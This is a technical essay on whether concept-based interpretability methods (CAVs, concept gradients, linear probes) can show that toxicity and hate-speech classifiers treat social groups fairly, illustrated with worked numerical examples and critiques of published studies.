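| | Civil: false sufficiency | Civil: magnitude | Jigsaw: false sufficiency | Jigsaw: magnitude | TweetEval: false sufficiency | TweetEval: magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

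Nejadgholi and colleagues write that the concept scores are in line with the challenge set. They are, in that TweetEval has the highest value on both measures for every emotion. Otherwise the measures mostly disagree:

- For anger, Civil and TweetEval do almost equally badly on the challenge set (0.35 and 0.36), but TweetEval's magnitude is more than eight times as high.
- Jigsaw does better than Civil on the challenge set for all four emotions, yet its magnitude is higher every time.
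- Disgust has the highest magnitude in all three classifiers, but it is the emotion that Civil and Jigsaw handle best.

Across the eight results for Civil and Jigsaw, false sufficiency tends to fall as magnitude rises (correlation −0.57), the opposite of the expected relationship. Adding TweetEval's four results changes the correlation to +0.54, so the agreement between the two measures depends on one classifier. Even if the magnitudes were meaningless, the two measures would agree on the worst of the three classifiers a third of the time. The four emotions are not independent repetitions, because the classifiers are the same for each.

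The study warns that a good concept score doesn't prove a classifier free of flaws, and that the scores are meant only for comparisons. But when Civil and Jigsaw are compared, the magnitude and the challenge set give opposite answers. Using the scores also saves little work, because the challenge set took ten short templates per emotion and, like a word-swap test, works without the network's weights.

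### What else differs between the sentences

The challenge set is also an imperfect standard. Joshi and colleagues point out that texts sharing a concept but with different correct labels must differ in some other way, and the classifier may fail because of that other difference. They tested RoBERTa on whether one sentence implies another, using pairs that share most of their words but where the first doesn't imply the second. The model was right on 56% of such pairs from a challenge set and 94% of those with similar overlap from ordinary data. The challenge set contained constructions that were rare in the training data, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the model's low score there overstates how much it relies on shared words.

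The templates for the four emotions use different emotion words in their abusive and harmless versions. "Trash" and "vindictive" are both on the list for disgust, but "trash" insults a group while "vindictive" describes how its members feel. For anger, the abusive example has "abhorrent" and the harmless one has "infuriated". A classifier could tell such sentences apart by the emotion word alone. The HateCheck sentences use the same word in both versions, which may be one reason Civil and Jigsaw did so much worse on them. Another may be that the names of protected groups seem to raise Civil's toxicity logit whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

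The harmless example in the HateCheck pair begins with "You have to stop", which complicates the comparison. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that language models mistake addressing someone for toxicity. Among news comments that human raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. The model called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Personal attacks often address their target, so "you" is weak evidence of toxicity, but the model gives it too much weight.

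If the 2023 classifiers do the same, some of their errors on the denouncements have little to do with disgust. Testing two more sentences would help to check this. If "They have to stop calling [group] disgusting" scores much lower than the original sentence, "you" contributes to the error. If "You have to stop calling [group] wonderful" scores as high as the original, negative emotion isn't needed to explain the error.

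Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on HateCheck, and all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. Yet one of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. It missed "Women are just so sickening", for example, so it gave disgust too little weight, and only for one group. In 22 of the 30 templates where this happened, it explained the sentence about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, while recognising an attack on a protected group in another version. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, had also found that more detailed definitions affect models differently.

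### Concept gradients

A CAV assumes that a concept has the same direction in every text. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, dropped this assumption. (They are not the team that ran the word-swap tests in 2018.) They fine-tuned one RoBERTa network, f, to predict toxicity. A second network, g, started from f's weights and learned to predict five concepts: obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. For each concept and text x, they computed the concept gradient

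CG(x) = ∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

This estimates how much f rises per unit increase in g, for a small step. If ∇f is (3, −1) and ∇g is (2, 0), the result is 6/4 = 1.5. The concept's direction can vary from text to text because ∇g can. This flexibility seems useful, because g predicted the concepts with 89.6% average accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a linear classifier.

The toxicity network was trained on 36,000 news comments, half of them toxic, and misclassified 232 of 10,000 test comments. A language model then listed words that might be responsible for the errors and sorted them into groups. The word-concept alignment score for a group of words T is the average of |CG(x)| over all comments that contain a word from T. The concept "insult" had the highest score for the group the researchers examined most closely, and they concluded that the network relies too heavily on insults.

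The score can't establish that the network relies too heavily on insults, because it averages over all comments with those words, including abusive ones that the network rightly flagged, where relying on insults is correct. Also, 161 of the 232 errors were toxic comments that the network missed, which too much weight on insults would hardly explain.

A more direct comparison is between the harmless comments that the network flagged and those it passed. The average concept gradient for "insult" was −0.038 for the flagged comments and −0.116 for the others, so the network was less sensitive to the concept in the comments it got wrong. The other four concepts show the same pattern. These results aren't evidence of over-reliance, but they don't rule it out, because a gradient measures the effect of a small further change, not how much an insult already in the comment contributed.

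Garg and colleagues also tried to fix this. They retrained the network on 4,000 comments, then added 1,000 toxic sentences, written by a language model, that avoided the suspect words. On 200 new comments, errors rose from 18 to 24, although Garg and colleagues claim they fell. All six additional errors were harmless comments that the network now flagged.

In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, the new sentences addressed the words' probability of necessity, when the problem was their probability of sufficiency. A network learns from toxic sentences without the words that the words aren't necessary for toxicity, but it needs harmless sentences with the words to learn that they aren't sufficient. Garg and colleagues rejected that option because they thought such words inherently contribute to toxicity, but their own test data include the harmless comment "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls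 team". Some of the new sentences may also have done harm. They labelled "Can you please stop spreading misinformation and lies?" as toxic, though it has much the same form as HateCheck's harmless denouncements.

### Is an insult something other than toxicity?

False sufficiency requires a concept that can occur in harmless texts. Negative emotion and profanity both qualify, because one can define each with a word list that doesn't mention abuse, and harmless sentences with those words are easy to find.

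"Insult" is a doubtful example of a concept that a classifier can rely on too heavily. The Civil Comments data treat insults as a subtype of toxicity. The rating scheme defines toxic comments as rude or disrespectful, and it's hard to think of a sincere insult that is neither. If nearly every insult is toxic, a classifier that treats an insult as enough to make a comment toxic is right. Garg and colleagues counted a comment as an insult if its insult rating was above zero, but as toxic only if its toxicity rating was above one half. A comment labelled as an insult but not as toxic may therefore reflect disagreement among the raters rather than a context that makes the insult acceptable.

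If the labels for a concept mostly coincide with those for toxicity, the concept model g learns nearly the same task as the toxicity network f, and their gradients will tend to point the same way. "Insult" could then get a high score even if f has no separate representation of insults.

The scores may also have the wrong names. In the training data, 49% of the comments were labelled as insults, 33% as obscene and 29% as identity attacks. In the published test results, the concepts with those shares are called "obscene", "insult" and "sexual explicit", respectively. Somebody probably mixed up the names in at least one place, and if the same happened with the concept gradients, the scores for "insult" belong to another concept.

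Another experiment by Garg and colleagues avoids the overlap. It used HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, with race, religion and gender as the concepts. A post can be about religion without being hateful, so a classifier that treated religion as sufficient for hate would clearly be wrong. The average concept gradient for religion was 0.208 for hateful posts that the classifier correctly flagged and −0.078 for harmless posts that it correctly left unflagged. For harmless posts that it wrongly flagged, the average was also negative (−0.046), which gives no sign that mentioning religion caused those errors.

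## When does a learned feature match a human concept, and what if it does not?

Garg and colleagues may have labeled another concept's scores "insult". Such a mix-up is easy to correct once someone notices it. It is harder to tell whether a name fits when nobody has mixed anything up. For example, Nejadgholi and colleagues assumed that the direction they called negative sentiment really stands for negative sentiment, and testing that assumption requires a definition of alignment.

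### Turning one knob at a time

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define alignment with a thought experiment. A person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, and a display showing the values of a network's learned variables. Turning the colour knob changes the colour of the object in a picture but not its shape. If one value on the display then changes in a way the person can predict, they can name that variable "colour". Marconato and colleagues call this name transfer.

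In symbols, let G₁, …, Gₙ be the values of the human concepts for some input, and let M_j be a learned variable that people want to interpret. The variable is aligned if

M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) picks out the one concept that belongs to variable j, N_j is random noise unrelated to the concepts, and μ_j is a function. Two conditions have to hold:

- D1: as long as the concept G_π(j) stays fixed, M_j does not change when the other concepts change.
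- D2: averaged over the noise, M_j always rises as G_π(j) rises, or always falls.

Several variables may share a concept, as when one gives a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

For a toxicity classifier, M_j could be the dot product of a comment's representation with a direction named "negative sentiment". D1 then requires M_j to be the same for "Women are terrible" and "Muslims are terrible", and for a long comment and a short one that are equally negative. D2 requires M_j to rise at every step from "wonderful" through "ordinary" to "terrible".

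A feature named "mentions Muslims" has to meet the same conditions. It must be higher for comments that mention Muslims than for comments that don't, and it must stay the same when a comment becomes friendlier or angrier. The group is also a concept that someone has to define. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) assigned 136 documents to its minority group when it searched for keywords, but only 59 when it used a program that recognises names of ethnic groups.

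D1 alone would allow some misleading names. Suppose a feature measures how strong a comment's sentiment is, whether good or bad. It is high for "terrible" and "wonderful" and low for "ordinary". A researcher who compared only very negative sentences with neutral ones would call it negative sentiment, even though it is also high for praise. The feature satisfies D1 because it responds only to sentiment, but D2 rules it out.

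Even D2 does not determine whether a feature should be named for a concept or for its opposite, because it also accepts a feature that falls steadily as negativity rises. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a model whose concepts mean the opposite of their names but still fit the task perfectly well.

The knobs are harder to imagine for language because its concepts are rarely independent, as with the religion and the building in "Christians go to church". Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, using the example of a piece of metal whose colour depends on its temperature. Turning the temperature knob changes both, and the learned variables should change in the same way. But they acknowledge that no existing measure of alignment suits concepts that depend on one another. For text, the definition therefore helps us work out what a claim of alignment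 implies, but nobody can yet fully test whether a model meets it.

A fairness claim also needs more than alignment, because a classifier may not use a direction even if it is perfectly aligned with a human concept. Marconato and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the link between the extracted concepts and the network's own representation, and treat it separately from alignment.

### Concept leakage

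A common way to violate D1 is concept leakage, in which a variable named after one concept also carries information about another. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it in an experiment with images of white shapes on a black background. A network learned to output the shape and size of objects in the centre of the picture. In other pictures, the object was near the top right or bottom left corner, and a second classifier predicted which corner from the network's shape and size outputs alone. Its predictions were better than chance, so these two variables must have carried some information about position.

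They define leakage, Λ, as how much higher the average log-probability of the right answer is for the best predictor that can use the variables than for the best predictor that can't. To apply this to a sentiment feature, one could collect comments in which negativity is equally common for every group, then try to guess the group from the feature alone. If the feature stands only for sentiment, these guesses should be no better than guesses made without it.

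Marconato and colleagues prove that an aligned variable has no leakage. But a variable with no leakage can still contain information about other concepts, although they argue that it can't. Suppose a sentiment feature also responds to a comment's length. If comments about every group are equally long, the feature is useless for guessing the group, so its leakage on that task is zero, yet it still fails D1.

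Real concepts often predict a label legitimately. Negative sentiment does help to predict toxicity, so a sentiment score that predicts toxicity isn't leaking for that reason alone. A score proposed in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) therefore counts only the excess. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage of concept i is

max(0, [I(c_i; y) − I(c_i*; y)] / H(y)),

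where c_i is the model's score for the concept, c_i* the correct value and y the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and I is how much of it disappears once one knows the concept.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model's predictions worse and often improves them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict "male" and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

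### Whose concept?

Marconato and colleagues define alignment relative to a particular person, since a doctor and a patient don't have the same concepts. Even people given the same definition of toxicity disagree about what counts as toxic.

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected judgements on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

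Some of that 27.5% is unrelated to group membership, because two panels of three people from the same group would also sometimes disagree. Agreement among the raters was only moderate, between 0.30 and 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the direction of the disagreement matters for fairness, because a classifier that learned the outsiders' concept of toxicity would be too strict about some groups and too lenient about others, by those groups' own standards. Existing moderation tools matched the members' judgements on an average of 63.6% of posts, barely more than the roughly 60% they would have matched by calling every post harmless.

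Annotators' toxicity ratings vary with their beliefs as well as their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African-American English as toxic.

Asking only members of the group doesn't settle the question either, because they often disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people judged posts containing a slur against their own community, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement within each community was between 0.06 and 0.21. The raters were few and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people. Still, the study shows that the same slur can be an attack, a friendly form of address, a proud description of oneself, or the subject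 of a discussion about slurs, so even a feature that detects the word perfectly doesn't match any of these concepts.

Researchers can define a concept narrowly before they look for it. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this in *What are They Thinking?* for four concepts, including ambition and envy. For each concept, they wrote a definition and generated thousands of pairs of sentences with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. A language model labelled the sentences, and people checked several hundred labels per concept. Even so, the researchers admit that some of the examples were "quite subjective".

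A researcher can define the concept they mean, but other people may still understand it differently. Hanu's classifier learned from many people's combined ratings, so the concept of toxicity it learned may be closer to an average of the raters' concepts than to any one rater's. A claim that one of its features matches toxicity is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies whose concept of toxicity they mean.

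### Concepts that only one side has

A feature may also fail to match any human concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, divide concepts into those that only people have, those that only machines have, and those that both have. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences between the human and machine versions of even the shared concepts.

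One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. They suggest calling what it detects "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Researchers like to find familiar concepts in networks, and a familiar name makes it easy to stop looking once they find something similar.

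Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, so their paper isn't evidence of how large the difference is. Their best evidence that machine-only concepts exist is an earlier study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. One could object that language models learn from human writing, and that their concepts will come closer to ours as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues answer that the gap will instead widen as systems gain superhuman abilities. We can't conclude much about a toxicity classifier from either argument, because it is no better than people at its task but can still have learned odd shortcuts.

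Giving the feature a new name is more honest, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is fair. Even if the classifier gives sentiment_M the same weight for every group, we still have to know how sentiment_M relates to hostility before concluding that the classifier treats hostility equally across groups.

### Concepts as sets of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, propose a way to measure that relation. They treat a concept as the set C of all inputs to which it applies, and a feature as the set θ of all inputs that activate it. The mismatch is the share of inputs that belong to one set but not the other, which includes both missed cases and false alarms. They also use the F1 score, which is

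F1 = 2 × |C ∩ θ| / (|C| + |θ|),

where |C| is the number of inputs in C and C ∩ θ contains the inputs in both sets. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. On this view, a feature without a human name is simply a set that people haven't named, and one can still measure its overlap with any concept they have.

Learned features often overlap only modestly with human concepts. Zhang and colleagues tried to match human labels with the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a representation as a few active units from a large learned set. In one of their examples, the best single unit for sentences from one-star Yelp reviews had an F1 of 0.54, and requiring three units to be active together raised it to 0.59. Some of this mismatch may come from the labels, since a single sentence often doesn't reveal how many stars the reviewer gave. In the language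 model Gemma-2-2B, they looked for units that match the first letter of a word, which is among the clearest human concepts. Across 36 autoencoders, only 5% of the letters they tested had a close match. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" somewhere near the start.

The result depends on the choice of inputs. A rule describing the unit for "b" had an F1 of 0.93 on one set of held-out tokens and 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Two different concepts can also apply to the same inputs in a small collection, as negative sentiment and unflattering adjectives do in the "They are [adjective]" sentences, and then no overlap score can show which of the two a feature represents.

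### Two groups, fifty comments each

The overlap between a feature and a concept can also differ between groups, and then treating the feature equally doesn't guarantee treating the concept equally. For example, a hypothetical website has 50 comments about group A and 50 about group B. In each group, 20 comments are truly negative and 30 are harmless. The feature named "negative sentiment" is active on exactly the 20 negative comments about group A. For group B, it is active on 15 of the negative comments and 10 of the harmless ones.

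| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative comments that activate the feature | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 35 of 40 |
| Harmless comments that activate the feature | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 60 |
| Comments on which feature and concept disagree | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

If the classifier gives this feature the same weight for both groups and flags every comment that activates it, it wrongly flags a third of the harmless comments about B and none of those about A. Its procedure still counts as fair if fairness is measured by feature weights.

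The problem would barely show up in a leakage score. The feature is active on 20 of 50 comments about A and 25 of 50 about B, so it barely predicts which group a comment concerns. With the group in place of the label, the formula above gives 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the feature were active on only 5 harmless comments about B instead of 10, the score would be zero, because the false alarms would offset the missed cases and the feature would be active equally often for both groups.

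Psychologists know this problem from questionnaires, where they require measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way for everyone. According to *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), a question fails this requirement if people from different groups with the same level of a trait have different chances of giving a certain answer. Here, a harmless comment never activates the feature if it is about A, but has a one-in-three chance of doing so if it is about B. Wang and Song apply the same standard to hate speech classifiers, and cite Jacobs and Wallach's argument that algorithmic unfairness often begins with a measurement that departs from its concept differently for different groups.

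A weaker standard, metric invariance, requires a measurement to rise equally fast with the trait in every group but allows it to start from a different level in each. A fixed offset between groups, which could explain much of what the sentiment study found, would be compatible with metric invariance but not with full invariance.

*Position* (2025), a paper on giving human personality tests to AI systems, points out that when a test works better for one group than another, the test may be flawed, or the thing it measures may differ between the groups. Both explanations could apply here. The examples that defined the concept may have been mostly about group A. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns of this problem in medical imaging, where a concept defined with images of majority patients may mean less for minority patients.

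Alternatively, the labels may be wrong. Suppose outsiders labelled the comments, and members of group B say that 8 of the 10 supposedly harmless comments the feature reacted to are negative. By the members' labels, the feature detects 23 of 28 negative comments and wrongly reacts to only 2 of 22 harmless ones. Its F1 for group B rises from 0.67 to 0.87 without any change to the feature or the comments, so most of the apparent unfairness came from the outsiders' concept of a negative comment.

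### Four ways to reach a wrong conclusion

A study of a classifier's fairness usually tries to find out whether it treats groups unequally, why it does so, and what to change. A mismatch can produce a wrong answer to any of these, and the first can go wrong in two directions. The first two errors follow from a simple product. The effect of a concept on the logit is

effect = w × r,

where r is how much the concept moves the feature, and w is how much the logit rises per unit of the feature. Researchers who take small steps along a direction measure w. Fair treatment of the concept requires w × r to be the same for every group.

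A false alarm occurs when w differs between A and B but the product doesn't. Suppose hostility raises the feature by 2 units in comments about A and by 1 unit in comments about B, while w, the rise in the logit per unit of the feature, is 1 for A and 2 for B. Hostility then raises the logit by 2 in both cases, but a researcher who measures only w would report that it counts twice as much against people who write about B. The curved tanh function in the classification head can make w differ in this way.

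Comparing weights can also miss bias when w is equal for both groups, as in the example with fifty comments. Here r is the share of negative comments that activate the feature minus the share of harmless comments that do. It is 1 for group A but only 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42 for group B, so the classifier is less than half as good at responding to real negativity about B as about A.

A feature's name can lead researchers to explain a real bias incorrectly. Suppose the feature named "negative sentiment" also responds to African-American English, and the classifier therefore scores harmless comments in that dialect as too hostile. A researcher who finds the feature active on these comments would attribute the high scores to the comments' content, when the cause is the dialect. The same opinions in standard English would get lower scores.

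Repairs can fail for the same reason. A team might find that its classifier flags many harmless comments about Muslims. The feature most responsible is labelled "hostility towards Muslims", so the team adds friendly comments about Muslims to the training data. If the feature actually responds to news of wars and bombings, the new comments contain nothing to correct it, and readers who discuss that news will still have their comments removed.

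Removing a feature carries a similar risk. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2025) removed a pattern interpreted as gender from a text classifier that predicts occupations, and a standard measure of unequal error rates improved by only 0.0027. In image models, *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features for gender also carried information about hair, so removing them also impaired hair recognition.

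### How good does the match have to be?

Requiring a perfect match may be too strict, because people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently. Marconato and colleagues agree that an approximate match is enough. They say the acceptable error depends on the application, and the match has to hold only for the inputs and concepts that come up in the explanations. For example, to understand how a model recognises ripe apples, we need its concept of red to match ours for apples, but its concept of blue hardly matters.

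*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful, because a list of human concepts is nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to one will often be inaccurate. The evidence comes from images. A bird classifier limited to 22 named concepts identified 48% of birds correctly. A version with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73%, and recognised the named concepts about as well. For each species, about 4.3 of the five units the larger model relied on most were the same as in the limited model, compared with about 4.5 between two training runs of the limited model. The overlap between the larger and limited models fell to 2.0 when training did not also reward right answers after a person had supplied the correct concept values.

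These results show that a partial explanation can be accurate about what it covers. They are less reassuring about fairness because they are averages over all birds, and an average can hide a mismatch in one group. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leaked information may let a model learn shortcuts that make it unfair, but considers this a general problem of neural networks and does not address it.

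When comparing groups, it matters more that a feature matches the concept equally well for each group than that it matches well overall. Suppose the feature in the example were as inaccurate for group A as it is for group B, active on 15 of the 20 negative comments and 10 of the 30 harmless ones. Its overall F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.67. But r would be 0.42 for both groups, so equal weights would mean equal average responses to negativity, and the classifier would wrongly flag the same share of harmless comments about each group. The comparison between groups would therefore be correct with this less accurate feature, although it is false with the original one.

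This also limits how far one can relax the definition. A study that compares groups can't restrict the match to convenient inputs such as short template sentences, because the match has to hold equally well for the comments people actually write about each group. Checking this requires separate labels for each group, preferably from people who belong to it. Without them, the measurement can show only how the classifier responds to a direction, not how it treats negative sentiment.

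## Why can an accurate concept detector track the wrong thing?

Researchers usually check a probe or CAV by its accuracy on new examples. If a probe for negative sentiment sorts 95% of new sentences correctly, it can tell the two sets of sentences apart, but it may be doing so by something other than sentiment.

### Horse detectors trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes that never saw the concept they were supposed to detect. They worked with images, a network that recognises everyday objects, and 148 concepts such as "horse", "car" and "building". For horses, the procedure was:

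1. Train an ordinary probe on the network's representations of 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on 200 new images, half of them with horses.

On average across all the concepts, the second probe classified 74% of the new images correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that appear alongside the concept, such as the pasture around a horse.

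The procedure itself produces part of this result. The first probe selected the false positives, so a second probe trained on them will tend to copy the first, whatever the first has learned. Some false positives may also share real properties with the concept. If the first probe mistakes cows for horses, a second probe trained on cows might recognise horses by their legs rather than by pasture.

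In a more direct experiment, they replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the concept, and the ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Pasted images look odd, which may explain some of the drop. But a probe trained to respond to the part of the image containing the object still reached 59%, down from 63%, so the pasted images contained some usable information about the object.

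The false-positive procedure would work for text as well. One could collect friendly comments that a sentiment probe wrongly classifies as negative, train a second probe on them, and test how well it detects negative comments. Swapping backgrounds is harder, because the same words often express both a comment's hostility and its topic. The 74% is only a warning, since the numbers may be quite different for text.

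Text probes make similar mistakes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be one such prompt.

The closest thing to a swapped background in text is a comment that contains a suspected cue but not the concept. *UNMASK* (2026) screens classifiers with such texts. It takes training examples that contain a cue but lack the label that usually goes with it, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the cue. The same check would work for probes. If a sentiment probe called 30% of friendly comments about Muslims negative, but only 5% of other friendly comments, it would be reacting to the mention of Muslims.

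### Why a probe may mix in another feature

If the network represents a concept poorly, a probe has to rely on other clues. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use an unrelated feature even when the concept's own feature separates the examples perfectly.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for profession and the second for gender. The examples are two women, at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two men, at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The gender number is positive for both women and negative for both men, so a probe can separate them using that number alone. Many training methods, however, favor the boundary with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

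| Example (profession, gender) | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, both weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Woman (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Woman (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 |

Using gender alone gives a margin of 1. Weighting profession and gender equally gives 1.41, the widest possible. The widest-margin probe for gender therefore relies as much on profession as on gender. It classifies all four examples correctly, but it would give a new woman at (−2, 1) a score of −0.71 and classify her as a man.

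Profession doesn't predict gender here, since each profession has one woman and one man. The probe uses profession because it helps separate the two people closest to the gender-only boundary. It shifts the other two toward the wrong side, but they are far enough from that boundary to still be classified correctly. The examples were already balanced by profession, and this did not prevent the error.

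The general result is a lemma about representations with two separate parts, z_p for the concept and z_m for the classifier's main task. Assume that z_p separates the examples perfectly, and take the widest-margin probe that uses only z_p. If z_m can separate the examples nearest to that probe's boundary, the widest-margin probe on the whole representation has the form

w_p · z_p + w_m · z_m, with w_m ≠ 0.

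The proof starts with the probe that uses only z_p, then adds a little weight on z_m. This moves the nearest examples farther from the boundary, and if the added weight is small enough, all other examples stay farther from the boundary than the old margin. The new probe therefore has a wider margin.

Real representations don't come in two separate parts. The lemma also shows only that the unwanted weight isn't zero, so it could be negligible in practice. Its assumption about training is fairly realistic, though, because logistic regression without a weight penalty approaches the widest-margin solution if a plane can separate the examples and training runs long enough. With 768 numbers per text and only a hundred texts, a plane nearly always can.

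Suppose a hiring classifier's logit is the profession number. Its gradient is (1, 0), and the dot product with the true gender direction, (0, 1), is zero. The dot product with the probe's direction, (0.71, 0.71), is 0.71, so a researcher using the probe would wrongly report that the classifier favours women. The same mistake affects methods that use probes to remove a concept from a representation.

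Taking the difference between averages would avoid the error in this example. The women's average is (0, 2) and the men's is (0, −2), so the difference, (0, 4), contains only gender information. But if three quarters of the women were at (1, 1) and three quarters of the men at (−1, −1), the difference would be (1, 3), which also contains some profession information. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' images, this method did no better than ordinary probes when the backgrounds changed (54%). More examples didn't help either, because a few counterexamples hardly move an average.

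In a toxicity classifier, the feature a sentiment probe is most likely to pick up by mistake is toxicity. If 80% of negative comments are toxic and 80% of the others are harmless, a pure toxicity detector identifies negative sentiment with 80% accuracy. A researcher who used its direction as the CAV would conclude that the classifier is sensitive to negative sentiment, when they had only shown that it responds to toxicity.

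### "Race" can mean two things

A probe that relies on something accompanying the concept should do worse on texts where that thing is missing. One test is to train the probe on one collection of texts and use it on another. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer did this for identity concepts such as gender, religion and disability. They computed CAVs with logistic regression on the representations of several language models. The table shows the average F1 scores.

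| Test data | CAV from the same dataset | CAV from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, labelled for gender | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Online comments, labelled for groups mentioned | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Stereotypical sentences, labelled for groups mentioned | not tested | 0.37 |
| Tweets, labelled for dialect | not tested | 0.08 |

The gender detector for biographies would pass any ordinary accuracy check even if it only recognised the subject's pronouns, because a biography is about one person and its pronouns usually reveal that person's gender. Such a detector would fail on online comments that mention women and men together or discuss women without using "she".

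The drop from 0.91 to 0.45 may exaggerate how wrong the direction is. An F1 score depends on the threshold above which the detector reports the concept, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another. A CAV could therefore rank the new texts quite well and still get a poor F1. F1 also tends to be lower when a concept is rare, and most of the groups are rare in the online comments, so comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

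The score of 0.08 has a different cause. Schröder and colleagues trained these detectors on texts that mention a race, then applied them to tweets labelled as African-American or "white" English. "Black people deserve better schools" mentions race in standard English, and a tweet about breakfast can be in African-American English without mentioning race. The race labels in the two datasets mark different concepts, so a perfect detector of one would be nearly useless for detecting the other.

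Language models may still represent who wrote a text. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti in which probes detected gender, race and socioeconomic status from indirect cues with AUCs of up to 0.995. The information may well have been available, but the detectors trained on mentions tracked something else.

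Language models also react differently to a stated identity than to text in the corresponding dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias when a prompt said that someone spoke a dialect than when the person's text was in dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) therefore gives models either one signal or the other. Researchers who search a toxicity classifier for "race" should also test the two separately, because a CAV computed from sentences that name Black people can't show how the classifier treats comments written in African-American English.

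Detectors of other concepts lose accuracy on new collections too. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. The probes' average agreement with the correct levels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 on a collection left out of training.

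Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared the probes with a simple program that used only the length of an essay, its sentences and its words. The probes' lead over this program shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. They conclude that the probes had learned things like topic, language and type of task, which correlate with proficiency within a collection. Some of the drop may instead come from the labels, because the collections also used different methods to rate proficiency.

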